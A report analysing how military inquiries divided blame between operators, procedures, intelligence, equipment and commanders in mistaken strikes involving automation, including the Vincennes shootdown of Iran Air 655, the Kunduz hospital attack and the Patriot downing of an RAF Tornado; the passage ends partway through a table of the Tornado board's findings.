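# How military investigations have divided blame for mistaken strikes involving automation

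## What does a military investigation of a mistaken strike decide?

A military investigation of a mistaken strike is an official inquiry into an attack that killed people the attacking force did not mean to kill or mistook for someone else. The investigators try to establish what happened and why. Some also advise on whether anyone deserves punishment, though they cannot impose it. *In Search of Answers* (Mahanty, 2020) reports that the US has conducted thousands of assessments and non-criminal investigations of civilian casualties since 2001, many of which received no public attention.

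Machines have done part of the work in some mistaken strikes for decades. In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes, which carried the computerised Aegis air-defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. In February 2026 a US attack on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). Both strikes involved partial automation, in which machines do some steps of finding, identifying, locating or engaging a target and people do the rest.

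### The targeting chain

The targeting chain is the series of steps from nominating a target, through checking, approval and attack, to assessing the result. In a planned strike it can take weeks. Analysts begin by proposing a target based on satellite images, intercepted communications and informants' reports. Computers now do much of the sorting. Decision-support systems, such as the US military's Maven Smart System, are software that gathers, ranks or displays information for the people who decide on a strike. They can put many sensor feeds on one map and flag objects that resemble vehicles or launchers. An analyst then has to judge what the object is and why it is worth attacking.

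Other analysts check the nomination. They confirm the location, check how old the intelligence is, and compare the site with the no-strike list, a database of places such as hospitals and schools that forces must not attack. Software makes the comparison instantly, but it can't flag a hospital or school that nobody has entered in the list.

The collateral damage estimate comes next. It is a standard calculation of the harm a chosen weapon is likely to do around the target. A program calculates how far blast and fragments will reach, and people enter the type of building and how many civilians they expect there at that hour. A commander with a legal adviser approves or refuses the strike, and a higher estimate generally sends the decision to a more senior commander. Staff then derive exact coordinates with mapping software and load them into a weapon that may steer itself by satellite navigation.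 A pilot may see the target before releasing a bomb, but the crew of a ship that launches a cruise missile will not. Afterwards, analysts study imagery to judge what the weapon did. When a target appears without warning, the same steps take only hours or minutes, and live drone video replaces much of the file.

In an air-defence engagement, machines do most of the early work, and people become involved towards the end, with very little time. Radar detects an aircraft, and software turns the echoes into a track with a speed, height and course. Identifying the aircraft is the hard part. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends it a coded radio query and reads the reply. A correct military reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence, because the aircraft may be hostile or an ally with a faulty set. The computer may combine the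 reply with the track's behaviour and attach a label. Operators accept or change the label, send radio warnings if they can, and report to an officer who orders fire or holds it. Some systems also have an automatic mode, in which the computer launches unless a person stops it.

Investigators face different problems in planned strikes and in air defence. An error behind a planned strike can sit in a database for years, and whoever made it may never learn of the attack. In air defence, the crew's mistakes are easy to find because the crew, the console and the recorded data are usually in one place and the data cover only a few minutes, but the people who designed the software are elsewhere.

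### The first US assessment

When a US regional headquarters such as Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, receives a report of dead civilians, it first decides whether a US strike killed them. Officers long called this deciding whether the report was "credible". The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023) sets the current rules. An assessment cell at the headquarters, or another unit, compares the report with the record of operations. If no operation matches in place and time, the unit may recommend going no further. Otherwise the assessors, who must have had no direct part in the strike, judge whether it "more likely than not" harmed civilians and, if so, how many and how. They can list lessons and recommend a full investigation. The commander or a delegate approves the result or sends it back. Commands must publish results at least quarterly,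 with exceptions for secrecy and pending cases, and must avoid the word "credible" when they do.

The written standard is low, and assessors can meet it without imagery. Before the 2023 rules, the military applied a higher standard in practice than the one it advertised, according to *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), a study that Congress required. The study also found that officials did too little to consult outside sources before they rejected a report.

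The system has since lost most of its staff. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that, by the end of fiscal year 2025, the department had fully met none of the eleven objectives in its civilian-harm plan and had stopped paying for the database meant to hold the cases. Turse reported that the Pentagon's civilian protection centre went from 40 people to nine during 2025, and officials told him that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. Central Command's own team fell from about ten to one, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*. Central Command's commander, Admiral Bradley Cooper, told a Senate committee that the command had not looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on Iranian hospitals and schools. Five days later he told a House committee that his team had assessed them over the weekend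 and that only the Minab report matched a US strike. The 2023 rules remain in force, and the Pentagon may restore part of the programme, Rose and Allam (2026) reported in August in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*.

The assessment affects blame because a report that fails it will seldom lead to an inquiry into why anyone died. Even a report that passes may reach the public only as part of a total, such as the 153 civilian deaths that the Pentagon acknowledged for 2025. That count left out everyone killed in airstrikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

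### The US command investigation

McNerney and colleagues distinguish assessments, which establish what happened, from investigations, which can establish why. A command investigation is an administrative inquiry, not a criminal trial, that a commander orders to establish facts and obtain recommendations. The Army's version, the AR 15-6 investigation, is named after the regulation that governs it, the Department of the Army's *Procedures for Administrative Investigations and Boards of Officers* (2016). A commander at any level can order one into an ordinary matter, but only a general can order one into the most serious incidents. For friendly fire, an attack that hits one's own or allied forces by mistake, the commander of the whole region or a delegate orders the investigation.

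The order for an investigation appoints an investigating officer and sets the questions. The officer must base each finding on a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the evidence for it outweighs the evidence against it, and may recommend anything from a change in training to discipline. The officer should also address policy, resources and leadership where they are relevant. After a lawyer reviews the report, it goes for approval, normally to the commander who ordered the investigation. That commander may approve, reject, change or add to the findings as long as the evidence supports the result. Nobody may publish any part of the report without permission from that commander or a freedom-of-information official, unless another law or rule allows it.

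Two of the regulation's safeguards affect how far up the ranks an investigation can place blame. A commander whose own policies or decisions are in question should hand the matter to the next superior. The investigating officer must also outrank anyone he or she may criticise, except in a military emergency. If the evidence points to someone more senior, the officer has to report that, and a higher-ranking investigator takes over that part. Only a handful of the Army's top officials can normally authorise an inquiry into alleged misconduct by a general. These rules are sensible protections against pressure from above, but they also mean that following a fault up the ranks, unlike following it down, requires a new decision by someone senior.

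A case without automation shows how closely a military investigation can examine a decision to fire. In June 2008 US soldiers in Paktika, Afghanistan, shot dead Naiz Mohamed, who was digging an irrigation ditch with his son. Their company commander thought they were planting a bomb. The task force commander appointed an investigator the next day, although nobody suspected a crime. The inquiry took 40 days and filled more than 92 pages. The investigator found that four soldiers with several scopes could not see the trench from their post. A reviewing commander concluded that the company commander should have moved his men for a better look before authorising lethal fire.

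Mahanty, who worked on a review of more than 220 such investigations, found much to admire in them but had one large reservation, which was that investigators had interviewed civilians in only one case in five. The military has also used these investigations less since 2014, when the volume of reports from Iraq and Syria led it to add a short assessment after the first report and before any investigation.

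### Israeli, British, aviation and UN inquiries

Israel sends most doubtful strikes to its General Staff Fact-Finding and Assessment Mechanism. The chief of the general staff ordered its creation during the 2014 Gaza war, on the advice of a public commission, according to the Israeli military's own account, *Addressing Alleged Misconduct in the Context of the War in Gaza* (2024). A major general heads it. In 2014 its teams included legal advisers but nobody from the operation's chain of command, according to the Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *IDF investigating exceptional incidents from Operation Protective Edge* (2014). The mechanism can recommend operational changes, but its first job is to supply facts to the Military Advocate General, the chief military lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation.

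The test for that decision is reasonable suspicion of a crime. When the Israeli military closes a case, it has found no such suspicion, but it may still accept that somebody made a grave mistake. The public generally sees the decision and a summary, without the file behind them. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* recounts that on 19 August 2026 the military announced decisions on five Gaza incidents together, including the killing of workers from the charity World Central Kitchen.

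A British board of inquiry was a panel of serving officers that a senior commander convened after a serious loss. It made findings on the balance of probabilities, the same standard as the US preponderance of the evidence. By the time of the 2003 Iraq war, the Ministry of Defence said a board's purpose was to establish what had happened and learn lessons, without apportioning blame. A board could recommend changes to equipment, procedures and training. Senior officers added comments to the reports, and the ministry released edited versions for prominent cases. Service inquiries replaced the boards in 2008.

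If the victim is a civil aircraft, international aviation rules also apply. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the state where the aircraft came down runs a safety investigation or delegates it. The investigation's sole purpose is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame or liability, and the rules set no formal standard of proof. Investigators issue safety recommendations and a public final report, and other states with a stake in the aircraft can take part and comment. This arrangement is clearly weak when the state in charge also fired the missile, as in January 2020, when Iranian air defences shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752.

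A UN fact-finding mission is the type of investigation most removed from the military. The Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, usually creates one by resolution and has independent experts write the report. The experts commonly ask whether there are "reasonable grounds to believe" something happened, a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. They can recommend prosecutions, reparations or reforms, and they publish their findings. They cannot compel a military to hand over a radar log or produce a witness, so their reports tend to cover the victims and the site well but have weak evidence of what military personnel saw on their screens.

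### Cause and culpability

The cause of an error is what made it happen, and culpability is whether a person deserves blame or punishment for it. Suppose a sergeant copies a target's coordinates by hand from one program into another, because the two cannot exchange data, and swaps two digits. The second program gives no warning, and the bomb hits a farmhouse and kills a family.

The swapped digits caused the deaths, but how much blame the sergeant deserves depends on the circumstances. If a rule required a colleague to read the numbers back, and the sergeant skipped that step to finish early, most people would call the sergeant negligent. If the commander had sent the colleague elsewhere and left the sergeant alone on a sixteen-hour shift, the same mistake would seem almost blameless, and the commander would seem much more at fault despite not having typed the numbers.

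Official reports often blur explanation and blame. The commander who reviewed Naiz Mohamed's death wrote of a "failure to achieve" identification, which explains the shooting but also sounds like a reprimand. Some rules deliberately separate the two. When US commands pass on lessons from an investigation, the Department of Defense requires them to leave out findings on individuals' personal accountability. Discipline requires a separate decision and seldom follows an investigation, and courts decide legal liability.

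### The five places of fault

To compare inquiries that use different vocabularies, it helps to sort their findings by where they put the fault. Five places cover nearly everything:

- Operators: the people at the console, in the cockpit or at the analyst's desk, when they misread, mistype or ignore something.
- Procedures and training: the rules those people worked under and their preparation for the job.
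- Intelligence: what the force believed about the target, including out-of-date database entries.
- Equipment and software: sensors, displays, default settings, classification rules, and missing links between systems.
- Command decisions: choices by those in charge about whether to fire, how fast to work, how many staff to assign and how much risk to accept.

The case of the sergeant and the farmhouse could fall under operators (the slip), equipment and software (two programs that could not exchange data) and command decisions (the missing colleague). An inquiry that considered only the slip would describe it accurately but leave the next sergeant in the same position. Some findings could fit more than one category. An out-of-date entry counts as intelligence even though a computer displayed it. A confusing display counts as equipment, and if an operator misread it, that error also counts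 under operators. The scheme records where investigators placed the fault, and they may have been wrong.

### Which strikes are compared

This report compares strikes in which machines did part of the work, the attack hit the wrong people, and enough of an official inquiry is public to show its reasoning. It also includes Minab, although the public record there is still incomplete. Most of the cases killed civilians. A few were friendly fire, as when US Patriot missile batteries shot down British and American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These are included because their inquiries examined automation more deeply than most inquiries into civilian deaths. Investigators had access to the equipment, the logs and the surviving crews, and an allied government wanted answers.

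Published inquiries are mostly American and mostly concern strikes that drew journalists, lawsuits or foreign governments, so they cannot show how often automation contributes to mistakes. McNerney and colleagues found that the detail in US investigations varied widely, and that even people involved in an incident often never saw the results. Censors remove names, such as that of the company commander in Paktika, as well as intelligence sources and details of how weapons performed. Public versions therefore probably understate faults in intelligence and equipment compared with operator errors. If a report does not mention software, the software may have worked, the investigator may not have asked about it, or censors may have removed the passage.

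## Who was blamed when the crew and their system disagreed?

In two US cases, a crew killed civilians while its own equipment held information that would have corrected the mistake. In July 1988, the crew of the cruiser Vincennes reported a diving fighter while the ship's radar was tracking a climbing airliner. In October 2015, an AC-130 gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, although its targeting system had by then pointed to the building the crew meant to hit. Both inquiries put most of the blame on people, but they also gathered evidence that equipment and procedures had made the mistakes easy to make.

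### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery were fighting Iranian gunboats. At 10:17 local time, four minutes after the Vincennes opened fire, an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Iran's air force used the same airfield, and the airliner's route led almost straight towards the ships. Two missiles from the Vincennes hit the airliner at 10:24.

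The same day, General George Crist, the head of Central Command, appointed his own director of policy and plans, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, to investigate. Fogarty's report, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), uses hearings and witness statements but relies mainly on magnetic tapes from Aegis, the ship's network of radar, computers and displays. Analysts could use the tapes to reconstruct where every aircraft was, second by second, and which buttons most of the console operators pressed, but not what the captain and the two senior officers beside him did at their consoles. Fogarty could therefore check the junior sailors' memories much more closely than their superiors'.

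The tapes show an aircraft that climbed from take-off until the missiles reached it at 13,500 feet. It answered IFF queries with a single code, 6760 in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use. The crew of the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, saw the same climb and a similar code. In the Vincennes's combat information centre, the room from which the crew directed the fighting, people believed they were watching an Iranian F-14 that was sending a military Mode II code, descending and speeding up. The ship's report to headquarters that evening put the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending, at 445 knots, when it had been near 13,000 feet and climbing, at about 385.

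The military code was probably real but came from another aircraft. The sailor who supervised identification had a separate IFF read-out, which displayed replies only from a distance he selected, called the range gate. He selected the airliner's symbol as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner flew towards the ship, but the gate stayed over the airfield because an operator had to move it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day were carrying radio signals unusually far over the sea, so a reply from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have reached the cruiser. The read-out displayed Mode II, code 1100, and the ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code.

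The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit. Aegis's main computer, which matches each IFF reply to an aircraft, never held a Mode II reply from this one, and Airbus had never delivered an airliner that could send such a reply. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed air reports to the senior officers, queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III. By then much of the room had heard "F-14", and another operator had put that label on the aircraft's symbol on the big screen. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the airline timetable and reported no scheduled flight, partly because the room was dark, the timetable crossed a time zone and Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late.

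The aircraft's track number also changed. Aegis first assigned it 4474. The Sides, which shared radar tracks with the cruiser by data link, was reporting the same aircraft as 4131. The Vincennes's computer matched the two tracks to one aircraft, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. Three minutes later a British warship, the Manchester, joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. Within about a minute an operator on the Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds. The friendly aircraft was flying at 448 knots, and two of the cruiser's crew later remembered their target's speed as 445 and 450 knots.

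Fogarty ruled out a mix-up between tracks because no second aircraft had carried the number 4131. His timeline allows for a different mix-up, in which someone asked about the airliner by its old number and got another aircraft's speed. The evidence for this is circumstantial, and the matching speeds alone would not explain the reports that the airliner was descending.

Those reports were partly due to the way the ship displayed altitude. The senior officers faced four screens, each 42 inches square, that showed aircraft as symbols with a course and speed but could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared only on a small character read-out at each console, among about ten other items such as bearing, range, grid position and IFF codes. Fogarty's list of those items includes no indication of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. To tell, an operator had to remember one altitude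 figure and compare it with the next.

The tactical information coordinator's figures were correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away, when he began reporting that it was descending. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have read out ranges, which really were falling, and listeners took them for altitudes, or that he might have confused the two figures on his read-out. Fogarty could also explain why one sailor firmly remembered a height of 7,800 feet, because the airliner passed through that height as it fell to the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

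Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. For most of that time he was watching the gunboats. One of his two guns had jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, throwing books and loose equipment across the room. One officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. He had permission to fire at 20 miles if the aircraft ignored warnings, but he held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. He then heard that it was descending towards him and speeding up. He turned the firing key at 10:24:05, about 20 seconds after the last accurate altitude report.

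Even the launch sequence confused the crew. The missile supervisor pressed the button requesting a guidance radar more than 20 times, but the officer who had to authorise it kept pressing the wrong buttons and being prompted to select a weapon. He pressed the right one three seconds after the captain had turned the firing key. Fogarty lists these keystrokes one by one in his timeline, but in his opinions he draws no conclusions from them about how the console worked.

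Two sailors on the Sides judged the aircraft to be a routine airline flight. Their captain decided it was no threat to his ship because it would not pass close by, it was emitting no radar signals, and an F-14 was a poor weapon against ships. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* puts that decision only seconds before the Vincennes fired. A crew with less advanced equipment could therefore read the situation correctly, although the Sides was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading towards it.

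### How the Navy's superiors divided the fault

Fogarty wrote that Aegis had performed excellently and "functioned as designed", and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He attributed the errors to how people had interpreted the data. Because the testimony differed so much from the tapes, Fogarty asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the tactical information coordinator was sure he was tracking an F-14, he unconsciously distorted new information to fit. The coordinator also thought the officer running the ship's air defence was weak and inexperienced, so he took the lead himself and the rest of the team accepted his reports.

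That officer held the post because of a change Captain Rogers had made before the ship reached the Gulf. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him, with the call sign "Golf Whiskey", and a less experienced man had taken over the old position. Golf Whiskey also had to talk to headquarters by radio about both the air and surface battles. Fogarty found that the change had left the man in the old position as little more than a console operator and made it harder for Golf Whiskey to assess the aircraft independently. In his endorsement of the report, Crist agreed that the change had removed a check on the reports reaching the captain, but he wrote that Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen this.

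Fogarty also found the crew adequately trained, although the Vincennes had deployed at short notice and missed two exercises that ships bound for the Gulf normally completed. In an exercise off the Philippines, the crew practised picking out attackers among ordinary air traffic, but relied mainly on Mode IV, the encrypted IFF signal of friendly forces. That method could not distinguish an Iranian airliner from an Iranian fighter, because neither could send Mode IV. Fogarty observed separately that the Navy's identification tools were designed mainly for the open ocean and that its weapons often reacted faster than its sensors could evaluate a target.

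Fogarty concluded that nobody in the Navy had been negligent or culpable. Crist was harder on Golf Whiskey, who had repeated to Rogers, as fact, the reports of a descent that subordinates were shouting. A glance at the read-out in front of him would have shown the altitude rising. Crist thought this last report "may have been pivotal".

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took the opposite view in the next endorsement. He called the altitude error the most puzzling of the mistakes but doubted that it was decisive. He thought the F-14 label was not critical either, because without it the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. In his view, the critical facts were that the aircraft had left a partly military airfield, was flying toward the ship during a battle and was ignoring warnings, and that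 Rogers had almost no time. Crowe said Iran bore the principal responsibility because it had let an airliner fly into a gunfight. He also wrote that finding errors was "not necessarily to suggest culpability".

Crowe's argument is a fair defence of the captain, but he did not pursue what it implies about the rule that made the aircraft a presumed enemy before anyone had misread a display. If correct IFF and altitude readings would have changed nothing, the important fault lay in that rule. The regional task force had told its ships to label every track originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The rule did not by itself permit them to fire, but it meant that every airliner from Bandar Abbas started out under suspicion. Near the end of his endorsement, Crist ordered a correction to the guidance but did not fault whoever had written it.

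Public copies of the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) black out most of what the report says about discipline. One copy includes a memo telling Crist that an administrative censure he had reported "should be withdrawn", but the censured officer's name is hidden. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identified Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig as the officer faulted for not checking the information he passed from the consoles to the captain. He was very probably the officer Crist had censured. The censure is the only known penalty from the inquiry, and it lasted about two weeks.

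Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci and Crowe presented the results on 19 August and released a 53-page version, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The verdict had leaked two weeks earlier, and Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the sailors were being blamed. Crowe had repeated the crew's mistakes in his first account. He said the aircraft was diving outside its air corridor, but it had been climbing inside it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

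The recommendations fit poorly with the finding that the machine was blameless. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to look for a way to make the IFF gate follow the selected aircraft. These changes correspond to the crew's two most important misreadings. Crowe, who had visited a mock-up of the Aegis displays with Carlucci, also wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. He recommended "some additional human engineering" so that a captain could separate crucial information from the rest without moving his eyes between displays.

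The list omitted one design weakness. The screen in front of Golf Whiskey showed the airliner's corridor, which was 20 miles wide, as a single line. Flight 655 was about three miles from the centreline and well inside the corridor, but Rogers took its position as evidence that it was not an airliner because he had usually seen airliners keep to the centre. Crowe considered the point minor, since an attacker might also use an air corridor.

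### What civil aviation investigators and psychologists added

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil flight, sent its own fact-finding team and completed a report in November 1988. It agreed that the crew had taken the airliner for a hostile military aircraft. Its main contribution was to explain why the airliner had not responded to the warnings, which Crowe had treated as evidence against it. The calls on the military distress frequency could not reach a civil aircraft. ICAO concluded that the pilots either were not listening to the civil distress frequency so early in the flight or did not realise that the calls on it were meant for them.

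Fogarty counted five calls from the Vincennes on the military frequency and four on the civil one. They addressed an "unidentified aircraft" or an "Iranian F-14" by course, speed and position, and Fogarty called the standard wording ambiguous. He thought the pilots were probably too busy with the climb and with two air traffic control centres to monitor the distress frequency. Each US ship in the Gulf had one suitable civil-band radio, which was tuned to that frequency, and retuning its preset channels could take an hour or more, so the Vincennes could not easily ask the control tower what had taken off. ICAO pressed for better coordination between warships and civil controllers, and Fogarty had recommended something similar.

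In October 1988 a group of psychologists testified to the House Armed Services Committee. They accepted that stress and expectation had affected what the crew perceived, but argued that the display was also at fault. People under pressure are known to see what they expect, so engineers can plan for it as they do for heat or salt water. A display that makes an operator remember one number and subtract it from another will cause more errors in battle than in a laboratory. Fogarty's medical advisers had explained why the coordinator got the altitude wrong, while the psychologists asked why nobody had designed a display that made the mistake less likely. Families of the dead later challenged the equipment's design in American courts, without success.

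### The hospital in Kunduz

In autumn 2015 the Taliban overran Kunduz, the first provincial capital they had taken since the US invasion. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) reported that by the night of 2 October, a US Special Forces team had been fighting there beside Afghan troops for five days. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) ran the city's trauma hospital and had given US forces its coordinates. The Intercept's *Searching for Ground Truth in the Kunduz Hospital Bombing* (2016) counted 105 patients there that night, including a few government soldiers and about 20 Taliban. A hospital keeps its legal protection when it treats wounded fighters.

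The attack killed 42 people, 14 of them MSF staff. Central Command (CENTCOM) brought in three generals from outside Afghanistan to investigate. They and their specialists interviewed more than 65 witnesses, including hospital staff, and assembled over 3,000 pages of evidence. General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, approved their report on 21 November and presented its findings four days later.

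The aircraft was an AC-130, a transport plane that circles a target and fires inwards from guns mounted in its side. The crew can type in coordinates, and a computer then points the cameras at that spot. That night the crew took off 69 minutes early because they had word of troops under fire. They missed the usual briefing and left without the no-strike data that would have identified the hospital. The data link failed in flight, so they could no longer send video or exchange electronic messages with headquarters, but they still had voice radio.

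The crew over Kunduz believed someone had fired a missile at them. They moved out to an orbit about eight miles from the area, much wider than normal, where their targeting system was less accurate. Afghan forces then asked for support against a former intelligence headquarters they thought the Taliban held. The crew received and entered the correct coordinates for the building, but the cameras pointed to an open field more than 300 metres from it.

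An open field was obviously the wrong target, so the crew looked nearby for a large building that matched the description given from the ground. The hospital, about 400 metres from the intended target, roughly matched. The US commander on the ground could see neither building and could only pass on what the Afghans told him. In the dark, the crew saw nothing that marked the compound as a hospital.

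When the aircraft later returned to its normal orbit, the same coordinates led the cameras to the right building. By Campbell's account, the crew had become fixated on the physical description and no longer relied on the coordinates. That was a bad mistake, but an understandable one. The system had already sent them to an empty field, so they now had two conflicting positions from it and a building that seemed to match what the ground force wanted. To know that the second position was better, they had to connect the first error with the distance of their orbit. But Campbell also pointed out that they had seen no hostile activity at the hospital. That and the changed position should have been enough to make them stop and ask.

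There was one more chance to stop the strike at 2:07 a.m., when the crew radioed their headquarters at Bagram that they were about to fire and gave the coordinates of the building they had chosen. The coordinates matched those of the hospital, which was on headquarters' no-strike list, but nobody noticed. The staff had no video of the target, and they believed that troops on the ground needed immediate help. The gunship opened fire a minute after the call.

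MSF began calling US officials at about 2:19. The military explained that it was at first unclear who was attacking the hospital, and that messages had to pass through several levels of command (Texas Public Radio, 2016). The two official accounts of how the strike ended differ slightly. In 2015, the military said that officers took 17 minutes to act and reached the aircraft too late (Smith, 2015, *Kunduz hospital attack*). In the 2016 account, the ground commander realised the mistake and halted the strike about half an hour after it began.

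### Sixteen people and one hospital

Campbell said that human error was the primary cause, and that failures of procedure and equipment had made it worse. Neither the people who requested the strike nor those who carried it out had taken proper steps to verify the target. The investigators also listed fatigue and the pace of operations among the causes. Unlike Fogarty, they included the equipment too, citing the failed data link and the loss of accuracy at long range. They found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but that nobody had known the building was a hospital.

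General Joseph Votel, who by then led Central Command, released a censored version of the report on 29 April 2016. He said that 16 people, including a general, had faced administrative or disciplinary action. The measures included suspension or removal from command, letters of reprimand, formal counselling and retraining. None faced criminal charges. The 16 included members of the aircrew, the ground team and the headquarters.

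MSF received a two-hour oral briefing the day before the report was published and saw the report itself only when the public did (Doctors Without Borders, 2016). Its president, Meinie Nicolai, called the findings an admission of an uncontrolled operation in a crowded city and could not understand why the crew had not called off the attack. MSF considered the penalties too light for the harm done. It also argued that a strike could be a grave breach of the laws of war without being intentional, and it repeated its unanswered call for an independent international inquiry.

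Votel replied that people normally reserve the term "war crime" for intentional acts. According to The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016), he said the hospital "was a protected facility, but it was misidentified during this engagement". He acknowledged that no gunfire had come from the hospital. His answer addresses what the crew knew, but MSF objected largely to how little they had done to find out. The military's own findings support MSF on that point more than Votel's reply suggests.

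### How far the design made the errors likely

The two inquiries put fault in similar places, although they weighed it differently:

| Place of fault | Flight 655 | Kunduz hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Attached a stray IFF code to the airliner and reported a descent that never happened | Trusted a description over the corrected position |
| Procedures and training | Presumed every track from Iran hostile; used ambiguous warnings | Took off without briefing or no-strike data; missed the match at headquarters |
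| Intelligence | Expected an attack over the holiday weekend and knew of F-14s at Bandar Abbas | Had the hospital's location, but not aboard the aircraft |
| Equipment and software | "Functioned as designed", yet needed display changes | Lost its data link, and lost accuracy at long range |
| Command decisions | Weakened a check on air reports | Requested the strike without verifying the target |

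There is a strong case for blaming the design of the Vincennes's system for the IFF error. An operator could select one aircraft while the read-out's gate was still picking up signals from another, and in a battle lasting minutes somebody was likely to forget to move the gate. Better training might have made this mistake rarer, but the Navy could have foreseen the problem before the disaster and built a gate that followed the selected aircraft, so that nobody had to remember to move it.

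Blame for the altitude error is less clear-cut. The display was too demanding for the coordinator, but he had apparently read it correctly for several minutes, and Golf Whiskey had the right figure in front of him. The large screen made the coordinator's mistake harder for others to catch because it showed the senior officers the label "F-14", which a person had entered, but not the altitude that the radar had measured. An officer who looked up to check a doubtful report would have seen the crew's own identification presented as if it were data.

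At Kunduz the equipment contributed earlier, because the first position it gave the crew was wrong and led them to the hospital. Campbell does not say in his account whether the display showed how reliable a position taken from eight miles out was. A visible margin of error could have changed how the crew understood the open field, and perhaps how they treated the second position. The failure at headquarters has a simpler remedy, which is to have a computer compare the coordinates with the list. Computers do this well, but here the check depended on busy people noticing the match within a minute.

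On the Vincennes, the correct data was spread across small read-outs while false reports filled the voice circuit. Over Kunduz, the system gave two answers, and no one established which was correct until later. Investigators with tapes, maps and weeks to work could easily pick out the good data. The crews had to find it amid conflicting information, some of it from the same equipment, so it would be wrong to conclude that the machines were right and the people simply ignored them.

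The time each crew had is a better reason for treating them differently. Rogers had under four minutes and believed he might lose his ship if he waited. The gunship crew were watching a quiet compound that posed no danger to them, and they could have delayed firing while they checked why the position had moved. That difference makes the heavier sanctions after Kunduz defensible. It is a much weaker explanation for why the officers responsible for the "assumed enemy" rule, who had months to think about airliners from Bandar Abbas, received no criticism.

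## Who was blamed when the weapon system misidentified the target?

The crew of the Vincennes got the airliner's height wrong even though the ship's computer had it right. In Iraq in 2003, by contrast, the US Army's Patriot missile batteries wrongly classified two friendly aircraft as incoming missiles. Soldiers accepted the classification, and three airmen died. In December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American jet after the ship's identification equipment failed to show that the jet was friendly. Official inquiries found faulty software or equipment behind both incidents, but they excused the Patriot crews and condemned the cruiser's captain.

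### How an aircraft can fit the profile of a missile

Patriot is a mobile air-defence system with a radar, a control station and launchers. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, its task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, and it had no assigned role against aircraft. But its crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which steer towards a radar's transmissions.

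Patriot's computer compares each track's height, speed and course with stored criteria for each kind of threat and takes account of any IFF reply. An anti-radiation missile typically flies fast, loses height and points at the radar. A jet descending towards an airfield near the battery can briefly move in much the same way. Once a track meets the criteria for a missile, the crew's screen shows the missile symbol.

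In semi-automatic mode, a soldier has to approve each launch, whereas in automatic mode the system launches unless a soldier stops it. The computer classifies targets in both modes, so a soldier who doubts the symbol needs information from another source, such as a radio call to headquarters.

### The loss of the British Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The pilot had just begun his descent and was a little below 18,000 feet when a US Patriot battery's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery's crew. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly. The British board of inquiry had the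 aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries, and its findings are in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The board named eight contributory factors. The right-hand column sorts them by the five places of fault.

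| Contributory factor | What the board found | Place of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | Far too broad for the known threat from Iraq | Equipment and software |
| Rules of engagement | Too weak to stop a crew firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft | Procedures and training |
| Firing doctrine and training | Taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system | Procedures and training |
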